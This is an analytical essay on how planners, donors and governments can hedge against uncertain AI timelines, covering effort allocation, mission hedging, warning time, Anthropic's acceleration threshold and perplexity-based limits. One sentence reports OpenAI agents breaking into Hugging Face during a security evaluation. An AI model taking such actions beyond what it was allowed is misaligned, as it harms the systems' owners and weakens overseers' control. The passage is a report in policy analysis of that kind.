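A planner who accepts the case for spreading effort still needs to know how much to put where. Suppose there are two cases, fast progress with probability p and slow progress with probability 1 − p, and preparation for one is useless in the other. The planner gives a share x of the available effort to the fast case. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, and the expected benefit is

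p · ln x + (1 − p) · ln(1 − x).

This is largest where p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), so x = p. With a 30% chance of fast progress, 30% of the effort should go to that case.

The stakes may differ, though. If preparation matters s times as much under fast progress, perhaps because mistakes would be harder to correct, the first term counts s times and the best share becomes

x = s · p / (s · p + 1 − p).

If p is 30% and s is 3, this is 0.9/1.6, or 56%, so the planner puts more than half of the effort into a case they think probably won't happen.

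The answer also depends on how quickly returns diminish.

| When effort doubles | Share for fast progress, equal stakes | Share for fast progress, triple stakes |
|---|---|---|
| the benefit doubles | 0% | 100% |
| the benefit grows 1.4-fold | 16% | 62% |
| the benefit grows by a fixed amount | 30% | 56% |
| the remaining shortfall halves | 40% | 53% |

In the top row, returns don't diminish, so the planner should bet everything on one case. The faster returns diminish, the closer the best split is to half and half, and the less it depends on the probabilities.

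If returns to effort are logarithmic, a rough split loses surprisingly little. Suppose the right share for the fast case is 30%, but the planner is unsure of the probability and divides the effort equally. The loss is the same as wasting 8% of all the effort. Giving the fast case 10% is as bad as wasting 14%, and giving it 1% is as bad as wasting 54%. The planner can therefore tolerate forecast errors of ten or twenty percentage points here, but not the almost complete neglect of a case.

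The calculation applies to everyone's combined effort, because total preparation is what matters. If the right share for the fast case is 56% and 70 out of 100 specialists already work on it, the next one should work on the slow case, even if she expects fast progress. Ord applies this reasoning to current efforts. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do far too little to hedge against an early arrival. Specialists already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on an early arrival, though he admits that nobody has a full view of what they do.

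### Whether early arrival deserves extra weight

People disagree about the factor s in the formula. Many who work on AI risk believe that effort achieves more in scenarios where AI comes early, because fewer people will have prepared, so each one counts for more, and because the danger is greater. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, questions this. "Leverage" means the good that a given effort does if a particular scenario comes true. The note compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, without considering how likely each one is.

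A later date gives people time to gather resources. The effective altruism community, which supports much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. People would also understand the problem better, and the change would probably be slower. But governments and other funders would have noticed the danger by then, so any one person could add less.

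Forethought also points to a factor that the usual argument leaves out. The benefit of preventing an AI takeover is

(reduction in the risk) × (value of the future if there is no takeover),

and the second part may vary with the date as well. The note's two authors each estimated it by multiplying four probabilities, such as the chance that a few people don't seize all power, and the chance that those in charge have good enough values.

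| Full automation of AI research by the end of | First author's estimate | Second author's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(The first author's probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16.) Both authors think the future is worth most if the date is around 2035. An earlier date raises the risk that a small group takes control, and a later one raises the chance that authoritarian governments, especially China's, shape what follows. By these figures, someone should aim at the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 29% or 54% more in that scenario than in 2035, depending on whose estimates are used.

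Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once probably meet this condition. Funders probably don't, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People who want to improve the future in other ways, for instance by preventing coups that use AI, should tentatively aim at later dates. Their work matters only if there is no AI takeover, which is more likely with more time to prepare.

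The two authors disagree about the absolute value of the future by a factor of about three to five, and they say they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day. Their figures are therefore best used to see how much the missing factor could matter. Suppose effort reduces the risk three times as much in the fast case, but the future is worth 54% more in the slow one. Then s falls from 3 to 1.9, and the fast case's share falls from 56% to 45%, which is still far more than its 30% probability.

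A difference in probability can easily outweigh a difference in leverage of this size. The note appeared in January 2026, before METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Anyone who has since doubled their probability for a date around 2027 has more reason to prepare for it, even if Forethought is right about leverage.

Governments face a similar question. Sarma and colleagues set out the common argument that too little preparation does more harm than too much. If AI comes early and there are no safeguards, the harm could be severe. If it comes in 2050, the government has merely paid too soon for experts and testing laboratories that it can use anyway. But the study also sets out the counterargument that badly designed rules favour the large companies that can afford to comply with them, and that they can hamper defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook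 because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Taken to extremes, the argument for preparation would justify almost any precaution, since there is always some catastrophe that it might prevent. It is strongest for inexpensive measures that are useful in any case, and weak for the drastic ones that worry Narayanan and Kapoor.

### Small losses and large gains

Some bets require only a very rough forecast. An *asymmetric bet* has a small, capped loss and a possible gain many times larger. If the stake is c and a success pays back G, the bet is worth making on average when the chance of success is above c/G. For example, a stake of 20 that might pay back 200 is worth making if the chance of success is above 10%. Two people who put that chance at 15% and 60% should both take the bet, even though their forecasts are far apart.

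The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb recommends pairing such bets with extremely safe investments, a strategy he calls a *barbell*. *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy* (Geman, Geman and Taleb, 2014) defines it as a mixture of maximal conservatism for one part of a portfolio and high risk for the rest. Someone who keeps 80% in something safe can't lose more than 20%, however wrong their forecasts for the rest are. Starting with $100, they end up with $80 if the risky part is lost and $280 if it grows tenfold. If a portfolio takes a moderate risk with everything, its largest loss has to be estimated with a model of what can happen. That model may be wrong, so the portfolio may be riskier than it looks.

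Geman and colleagues compare this with the Kelly criterion, a 1956 rule for sizing repeated bets that uses the same logarithm as the hedge formula above. A gambler who follows Kelly needs to know the average return and the worst possible result. A barbell only requires limiting the loss, which suits a field like AI where nobody knows the odds. In a 2012 speech reported by Hedgeweek, Taleb said that a portfolio with a lot of upside and a lot of downside is still fragile, so the limit on losses is essential. But that limit applies to each round separately, so someone who risks a fifth of their money each round and loses it five times in a row has only about a third of the original amount left.

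The same approach applies to time, skills and public budgets. An accountant who can't tell whether AI will take over her work within five years might keep her job and spend four hours a week learning to run AI agents on real bookkeeping. If AI improves quickly, she may be able to serve many more clients, and if it doesn't, she has lost some evenings. In case she loses her work, she could also keep her fixed costs low enough that her family could live on one income for a year while she retrains. This would mean living in a smaller flat than she could otherwise afford, even if she never needs to retrain.

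O'Reilly lists ten possible surprises and suggests a strategy for each that would make sense for a firm even without the surprise. One is that AI models become so cheap that they no longer give anyone an advantage. A firm that has put its own data and working methods in order could then gain a great deal, and it would lose at most some staff time. Another is that investors stop subsidising AI services. O'Reilly warns against business models that work only because investors pay 40% of the cost of running the AI. If that subsidy ended, the AI bill of a firm relying on it would rise by two thirds. A firm can also limit its losses in case electricity for data centres becomes scarce, by making sure most of its work could run on small models on its own computers.

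For a government, much of the downside is job losses. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance, retraining and benefits that move with a worker between jobs take years to legislate and administer. A parliament can pass the law now and let payments start only if unemployment rises sharply, so that a false alarm costs little more than the preparation. On the upside, public research and training bring benefits at any speed of AI progress, and they take so long to build up that stopping and restarting them with every new forecast would be wasteful. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators have the capacity to act early and to scale up what they do. A small team that can already test AI models fits this recommendation well, because it is cheap to keep and enlarging it in a crisis is much easier than creating a new one.

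These examples limit the loss in different ways, all imperfect. The accountant's year of savings won't help much if her whole profession is looking for work at the same time.

### Mission hedging

Some philanthropists have considered an unusual kind of hedge called *mission hedging*. For example, a donor who fears rapid AI progress could invest in AI companies, so that she has more money to fund safety research if that progress comes, which is when she would need it most.

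A simple example shows how it could work. The donor gives fast progress a 30% chance and thinks each dollar would do three times as much good in that case. An ordinary portfolio would leave her with 150 either way. AI shares would leave her with 200 if progress is fast and 100 if it is slow, which is only 130 on average. Weighted by the good it does, the ordinary portfolio comes to

0.3 · 3 · 150 + 0.7 · 150 = 240,

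and the AI shares to

0.3 · 3 · 200 + 0.7 · 100 = 250.

The hedge is the better choice even though it makes less money. But if the shares reached only 180 under fast progress, they would come to 232 and the hedge would be the worse choice. Whether she should hedge depends on how closely the shares follow AI progress and how much return she gives up.

In *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, which uses data up to 2022, Michael Dickens asked whether a donor's next dollar should go into AI companies or into a broad portfolio enlarged with borrowed money. Using industry revenue, benchmark scores and forecasts, he estimated the volatility of AI progress, meaning how much its pace varies around the average, at between 4% and 20% a year. He then looked for investments that moved with AI progress. Across whole industries, the correlation between revenue and share returns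 was only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Shares in chip makers had a correlation of 0.17 with AI benchmarks, hardly higher than the 0.15 for the American stock market as a whole. He took 0.5 as the upper limit on the correlation for a well-designed hedge.

At 20% volatility, the hedge beat a portfolio of the world's shares and bonds if its correlation with AI progress was at least 0.25. The minimum correlation rose to 0.3 at 15% volatility and 0.5 at 10%. Below 10% volatility, no plausible correlation was enough. The hedge lost in every case against a portfolio selected for features that have brought higher returns in the past. It also lost in an alternative model in which money keeps growing until transformative AI arrives.

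Dickens explains the result by comparing the donor with a bakery. If a bakery has a profit margin of 10% and wheat is its only cost, a 5% rise in the price of wheat cuts its profit by almost half, so insurance against such a rise is very valuable. By contrast, if AI progress is 5% faster than expected, a donor's money becomes only slightly more useful. The bakery can also buy contracts that follow the price of wheat exactly, but no investment follows AI progress exactly. The donor also gives up the higher return she could have had from the broad portfolio.

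Dickens was 70% confident that donors concerned with AI safety should not put their next dollar into mission hedging. He admitted that he had more or less made up the formula for how AI progress changes the value of money, and that donors who can't or won't borrow should probably hedge. He also mentioned the objection that hedging by buying shares in AI companies might speed up what the donor fears.

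His figures are now old. He thought a good hedge was hard to find partly because AI was a small part of Google's business in 2022 and few companies worked only on AI. Both reasons have become weaker. He also thought hedging might be worthwhile if AI progress became much more volatile well before transformative AI arrived, and METR's doubling time has since roughly halved, which is at least a sign of that. A new calculation could come out differently, but it might not. He was assessing AI shares as a hedge, not as an investment. Someone who buys them because they think the market underestimates AI is making an ordinary bet on profits.

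### Losses that no hedge covers

*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) applies a similar idea to households, which might buy AI shares as partial insurance against an AI boom that takes away their income. Its simple model implies that this demand explains part of the high price of AI shares. If so, households pay for the insurance by accepting a lower expected return. The insurance is also incomplete because ordinary investors can't buy into all of the AI business. The possibility of human extinction makes the hedge less valuable, since nobody would be alive to spend the payout. Money or effort can help with the worst outcomes only by making them less likely.

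Hedges can also fail together. If three hedges each have a 20% chance of failing, all three will fail less than 1% of the time if they are independent, but 20% of the time if they all depend on the same event. An engineer who works for an AI company, keeps her savings in its shares and has learned to build only on its products would lose her job, her savings and most of the value of her skills if the company collapsed. Countries can have the same problem if their tax revenue, pensions and electricity plans all depend on continued AI investment.

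Finally, resources can be spread across too many bets. Many projects achieve nothing until they reach a certain size, so they don't fit the assumption of logarithmic returns, under which the first hour of work is the most valuable. If a laboratory for testing dangerous models needs ten people, a foundation that can pay for twelve and divides them equally among four problems will leave the laboratory with three people, too few to operate. It would do better to staff the laboratory fully and leave the other problems to other foundations. Similarly, a student who divides the time needed for one doctorate among five subjects won't complete a doctorate in any of them. A society can cover the whole range of dates while each of its members prepares for only one or two, but somebody then has to keep track of which cases nobody is preparing for.

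## Monitoring, and how much warning it can give

A planner who has prepared for AI capabilities to arrive either early or late will want to shift effort between the two as evidence comes in. Monitoring helps only if it can produce a signal that would change a decision, early enough for someone to act on it. For example, a hospital that employs forty typists to write up doctors' dictation could test each new model on its own recordings, having decided in advance to stop replacing typists who leave once a model makes fewer errors than its staff. It could then reduce the number of typists without dismissing anyone at short notice. The hospital gains nothing from following AI's best results in mathematics, because they wouldn't change its decision about typists.

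### The warning-time condition

People have to notice a signal, decide what to do and carry it out before the event arrives:

detection time + decision time + response time < warning time.

If the signal comes k doublings before the danger point and each doubling takes d months, the warning time is k · d.

Suppose a government believes that AI agents with a 50% time horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, would be dangerous without a new system of inspections. It sets its alarm at 40 hours, two doublings earlier. This gives 14 months of warning if horizons double every seven months, but only about seven months if they double every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure. If noticing the signal, passing a law and training the inspectors takes a year in all, the inspectors start work two months before agents reach 160 hours in the first case and almost five months after in the second.

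To get T months of warning, the government has to set its alarm at the danger level times 2^(−T/d).

| Doubling time | Warning from an alarm at 40 hours | Alarm level for 6 months' warning | Alarm level for 12 months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 88 hours | 49 hours |
| 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 50 hours | 16 hours |
| 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 16 hours | 1.6 hours |

The bottom row shows the result if the pace doubled once more. Models passed 1.6 hours in 2025, so a government that needs a year would have had to start before it knew the pace would change.

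Delays in detection can use up much of the warning time. A government that reviews the evidence once a year may notice a signal up to twelve months late, and at the most recent pace the horizon grows tenfold in that time. Measurement error makes this worse. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview was more than six times the lower end, while the danger point in the example is only four times the alarm point.

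An earlier alarm gives more time but is wrong more often. Suppose danger follows an early alarm one time in five, and a response costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100. Responding to every early alarm gains an average of 10 per alarm, even though four out of five responses are unnecessary. If the response costs 30, it loses an average of 10 per alarm, and the government needs either better evidence or a cheaper first step.

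The government can also shorten its response time. If it drafts the law and trains the first inspectors now, it may need only four months after the alarm, and two doublings of warning would then be enough even at the faster pace.

### What to watch

The available indicators differ in how early they move. The table runs roughly from the earliest to the latest.

| Indicator | Timing | Main weakness |
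|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing power | Leads new models by months or years | Reflects what companies expect, which may be wrong |
| AI's share of AI research | Leads gains in capability | Mostly private, with no agreed unit |
| Scores of internal models | Lead the scores of public models | Private |
| Scores of public models | Lag internal models, lead adoption | Tests run out of hard tasks |
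| Revenue | Lags capability | Also depends on prices and competition |
| Adoption and jobs | Lag capability, often by years | Too late for safety decisions |
| Incidents | Lag the ability that caused them, may lead worse incidents | Rare, and companies may not report them |

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment as highly robust signals, along with the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. They give low ratings to specific dates and forecasts of economic impact. The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, so a highly rated signal may still predict dates poorly.

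A company's spending commitments are evidence of what its managers believe, not of what its models will be able to do. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed itself to $895.4 billion of computing power. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. They make sense only if Anthropic expects to grow a great deal.

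Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the same quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), while METR was finding that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Someone who watched only revenue would have wrongly concluded that progress was slowing. Revenue lags capabilities because customers pay for models that Anthropic has already released, and many need months to put a new model to use.

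Incidents provide late warning, but they are hard to dismiss. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Even so, Cotra considers METR's report on Anthropic much more important news about AI risk than that attack. The report was evidence of how soon much stronger agents might follow, while the attack showed what existing ones would do.

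Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to match each decision to the evidence that bears on it. Safety and security measures should be based on AI's capabilities, because measures that wait for harm would come too late. Help for workers can follow observed changes in jobs and productivity. Public investment in innovation should continue whatever the indicators show. They think the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability is how much AI is speeding up AI research.

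### Commitments tied to thresholds

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a specific action if a specific observation is made. It shortens the time needed to decide, because people argue about what to do in advance. People who disagree about when the observation will come can also agree on the commitment, since someone who expects the observation in 2050 gives up little by promising to act on it.

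Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for revising plans that assume a late arrival: AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first trigger doesn't specify how often the AI must succeed. Since 80% time horizons are a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons, a model that completes two-week projects half the time would need two to two and a half more doublings to complete four out of five. At the latest pace, an official who required 80% success would act seven to nine months later than one who required 50%. The second trigger doesn't specify whether half of AI research means half of the code, the working hours or the good ideas, which are very different amounts of automation.

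#### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company doesn't think is close. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

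Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and outside researchers made several different judgements on the second condition. Zinner and Brinsa report most of them. METR gives its own view in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| Date | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, public risk report | AI speeds up research, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
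| August | Anthropic, private version | Best estimate just below 2, but plausibly above it |
| 2 November | Anthropic, stock-market filing | May meet the threshold imminently |
| 5 November | METR | Plausible that models of 15 July had crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra | Apparently already crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic, document on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has probably not met it |
| 10 November | Anthropic, new filing | Met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

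Some of these judgements are compatible because they cover different periods or subjects. METR assessed the situation as of July, when most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not yet", while Cotra used data up to October. Anthropic's document of 9 November concerns one model, and its filing a day later concerns the direction of its research as a whole.

The rest of the disagreement comes from the threshold itself. Anthropic compares the current pace with both the progress it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The two comparisons can give different ratios. dprkay reads METR's graph as showing a recent gain of 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate. If Anthropic's fastest sustained progress before AI helped was 20 points a year (an invented figure), the ratio is only 1.45.

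The policy also needs a rule for measurement error. METR's interval for the acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. If only the upper end had to pass 2, METR's estimate would have met the threshold in November, but if the lower end had to pass 2, the threshold would still be some way off. Without such a rule, small differences in wording matter a lot. METR calculated from the private August report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public phrase was accurate, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

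Anthropic can declare the threshold met based on an expected doubling, which makes the warning earlier. Benchmark scores rise only after the research that raises them, so a company that waits for scores is reacting to work done months before. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a score. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them, and it kept METR from publishing the forecasts.

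Crossing the threshold also has to lead to action. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and to use AI to search those records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports that outsiders review. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other companies don't. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Pausing releases doesn't by itself slow the research the threshold covers, because that research relies on internal models.

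### Pacing AI by how well it predicts text

The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed industry-wide thresholds. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

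Their suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from one process, learning to predict a very large body of data, and that companies should compare their models by how well they do this. A model reads a text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its *log-perplexity*, also called its loss, is

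−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or 0.69.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, the head of research at a leading developer, who expects further transformative capabilities once models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He says he doesn't know what those capabilities will be and that there may be nobody testing for them yet. He can forecast the perplexity but not what models will be able to do when they reach it, which is premise 3. He wants companies to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

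OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. At the old pace, OpenAI would have taken eleven months to get from 0.70 to 0.68. At the new pace, it would take about seven weeks, which leaves companies very little time to test for abilities they can't yet name.

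Perplexity needs no human graders, and it has stayed informative while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool but argues that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. He also published Anthropic's own figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures.

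His first objection is that log-perplexity measures only the result of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems, write code and behave well. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, and a limit on loss alone would not have distinguished between them. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or use the time to find better training methods for when the limit rises.

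Davidmanheim adds that loss per token depends on how a model splits text. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one splits it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500. The first has a loss per token of 0.80, which is above Pachocki's window, and the second has a loss per token of 0.67, which is below it. A company could therefore move away from a limit by using longer tokens, without making its model weaker. Measuring loss per character instead would solve this if all companies used the same text.

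These are strong objections to using loss as the only limit, but Pachocki proposed it alongside other measurements. Lorica would give at least as much attention to AI's share of the work of developing new models, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring those models.

### AI forecasters

An AI forecaster is an AI system that gives probabilities for future events. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best ones now match or beat top human forecasters on standard questions, such as who will win an election. Most of these leading systems are specialised and come from start-ups. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind in November, and Alexander expected them to match top humans by the end of the year.

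AI forecasters could make monitoring much faster. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question, and those weeks are a large part of a seven-month warning. An AI forecaster can update hundreds of forecasts every morning, and an official could look only at the ones that have changed.

We know less about how well AI forecasters handle conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at this, and the institute expected better measurements within a few months.

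Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead an official who wants to know what a policy would *cause*. Suppose a government is considering licences for large AI training runs, and there is a 30% chance that the coming year will be dangerous. The government has an 80% chance of introducing licences in a dangerous year and a 20% chance in a calm one. Licences cut the chance of a serious incident by a fifth, from 50% to 40% in a dangerous year and from 10% to 8% in a calm one. The correct forecast is then a 28% chance of an incident if the government introduces licences and 14% if it doesn't. Licences seem to double the risk because the government mostly introduces them when the risk is already high.

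The solution is to ask about dangerous and calm years separately. Ten such yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. Checking the answers is difficult because only one combination actually happens. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

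AI forecasters, like human ones, have also underestimated AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and that OpenAI published a solution to one in September. Some experts don't think these misses reveal any special problem with forecasting AI. But until the record improves, officials should be slow to rely on AI forecasters for predictions about AI progress.

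### Linking forecasts to decisions

In an April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts have little influence partly because of the questions they answer. Telling an official that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help her choose, because she still doesn't know whether anything she could do would change it. They recommend conditional questions tied to real choices, such as how a different investment plan or a diplomatic agreement would shift the expected dates. They add that senior officials have to organise this, since agencies rarely connect forecasts to planning on their own.

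AI forecasters have yet to prove themselves on these questions, and human forecasters' track records will always be incomplete too. If the official asks for one forecast with the agreement and one without, she can later score only the forecast for the option she chose.

The review's advice on monitoring fits the warning-time condition well. If transformative AI could come in the late 2020s, annual assessments are too slow, and agencies should follow several indicators continuously, as financial firms follow markets. Every indicator is flawed, so agreement among several matters more than any one of them. The review also recommends that AI companies develop a standard way to measure how much of their research AI automates, in a form they could share if they ever need to coordinate. But Sarma and colleagues admit that under the shortest credible timelines, much of what they recommend would not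 be ready in time.

### When watching fails

The most informative evidence is often private, like the scores of the unreleased models in METR's study of Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one either. The public did have some warning, because six weeks before METR's report Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its document on Claude Opus 5.5.

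Safety advocates can't dismiss Anthropic's worry that the details would help its competitors. One compromise is METR's arrangement, which let it see the private data and freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence behind them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that even METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz agrees. Voluntary sharing is likely to stay limited, because the first company to report its figures would give information to competitors and regulators and get nothing in return.

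Public tests run out of hard tasks, and their scores then give false reassurance. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many later models scored in the high 80s, only a few points apart, so an official who followed MMLU alone would have thought that progress had almost stopped. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that independent organisations keep secret and refresh every month. That would help with tasks a program can grade, but a test of month-long research projects can't be renewed so quickly.

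Finally, an organisation can keep monitoring because it doesn't want to act. When Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, it also wrote that it was still assessing the underlying data and "evaluating the implications". More data may well be worth having, but an observer might need half a year of new scores to tell with confidence whether Anthropic's faster pace is continuing. If a government has seven months of warning and its response takes four, it has about three months to notice the signal and decide, and waiting for one more quarter of data would use up all of them. It could instead set a date on which its response begins unless new evidence suggests otherwise.

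## Keeping options open, and when to commit

A warning helps only someone who can still change course. Suppose a city signs a thirty-year lease on an office for 5,000 clerks, and a year later it gets good evidence that AI will soon do most of their work. The city can no longer use the warning because it is already committed to the lease.

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a planner should allow building on wild land. The planner can allow building later, but can't restore the wilderness once it has been built on. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more about the land's value therefore has an extra reason to leave it alone, even if he doesn't mind risk. In the same year, Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* defined a decision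 as irreversible if it greatly reduces the available choices for a long time. Henry found that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible decisions too often.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied option value, the benefit of being able to decide later, to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that builds a factory pays for the building and gives up the chance to see how prices develop first. A factory that would make a small profit on average may therefore be a bad investment today.

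### A project that can wait

Suppose a state is deciding whether to build a large training centre for bookkeepers. The centre brings a benefit of 100 if AI progresses slowly and a loss of 80 if it progresses fast. The two cases are equally likely, so building now is worth

0.5 · 100 − 0.5 · 80 = 10.

The state could also wait until it knows how fast AI is progressing, and build only if progress is slow. The delay would reduce the benefit to 80, but the state would lose nothing if progress is fast. Waiting is then worth

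0.5 · 80 + 0.5 · 0 = 40.

On average, the delay costs the state 10 and saves it 40, so the option value is 30. An official who asked only whether the centre had a positive expected value would have approved it and left the state 30 worse off.

The result depends on how hard the decision is to undo. If the state rented a building and could close the centre at a loss of 20 instead of 80, starting now would be worth 50 − 10 = 40, the same as waiting. A planner who can't wait can sometimes get the same benefit by making the commitment easier to reverse.

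Now suppose the state can no longer count on getting its answer in time. There is a probability q that the answer arrives before the chance to build disappears, and the state gets nothing if it arrives too late. Waiting is then worth 40q, which is more than 10 only if q exceeds 25%. The required q rises quickly if the state is already fairly confident about AI.

| Chance that AI is slow | Value of building now | Value of waiting if the answer comes in time | Waiting is better if q exceeds |
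|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| 60% | 28 | 48 | 58% |
| 70% | 46 | 56 | 82% |
| 80% | 64 | 64 | 100% |

At 80% the state should stop waiting even if the answer is certain to come in time, because the answer would too rarely change its decision. Waiting also looks worse if missing the chance does harm. If the state loses 20 when the answer comes too late, waiting is worth 40q − 20(1 − q), where q is the chance that the answer comes in time. Even when the odds are even, q then has to exceed 50% to justify waiting.

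Fast change has two opposite effects on this calculation. It makes flexibility more valuable, because more depends on the outcome. If every payoff in the example doubles, building now is worth 20 and waiting is worth 80, so the option value rises from 30 to 60. But fast change also makes options expire sooner. If q falls to 20% at the same time, waiting is worth only 16, less than the 20 from building now, so the state should build now.

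### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the same problem for whole societies. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. Once they know the harms, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought its most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time pollution and congestion became obvious, people had already arranged their cities around cars. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could correct cheaply. He did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma.

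Compounding makes the dilemma worse by shortening the time between too early and too late. Suppose a health service could set a national standard for medical AI agents, with the same payoffs as in the training centre example. Setting the standard now yields 100 if it turns out to suit later agents and −80 if it doesn't. Waiting for trial results yields 80 or 0, respectively. The results are equally likely to arrive at any time in the next two years. After four more doublings of AI's time horizon, hospitals will have bought too many incompatible systems for a standard to be possible.

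| Doubling time | Four doublings take | Chance that results come in time | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 28 months | 100% | 40 |
| 3.6 months | 14.4 months | 60% | 24 |
| 1.8 months | 7.2 months | 30% | 12 |
| 1.2 months | 4.8 months | 20% | 8 |

Setting the standard now is worth 10, so waiting is still better at METR's latest pace of 3.6 months, but not at three times that pace. The table assumes that faster AI doesn't speed up the trials. If AI helped run them, the results might come sooner, though patients would take just as long to recover.

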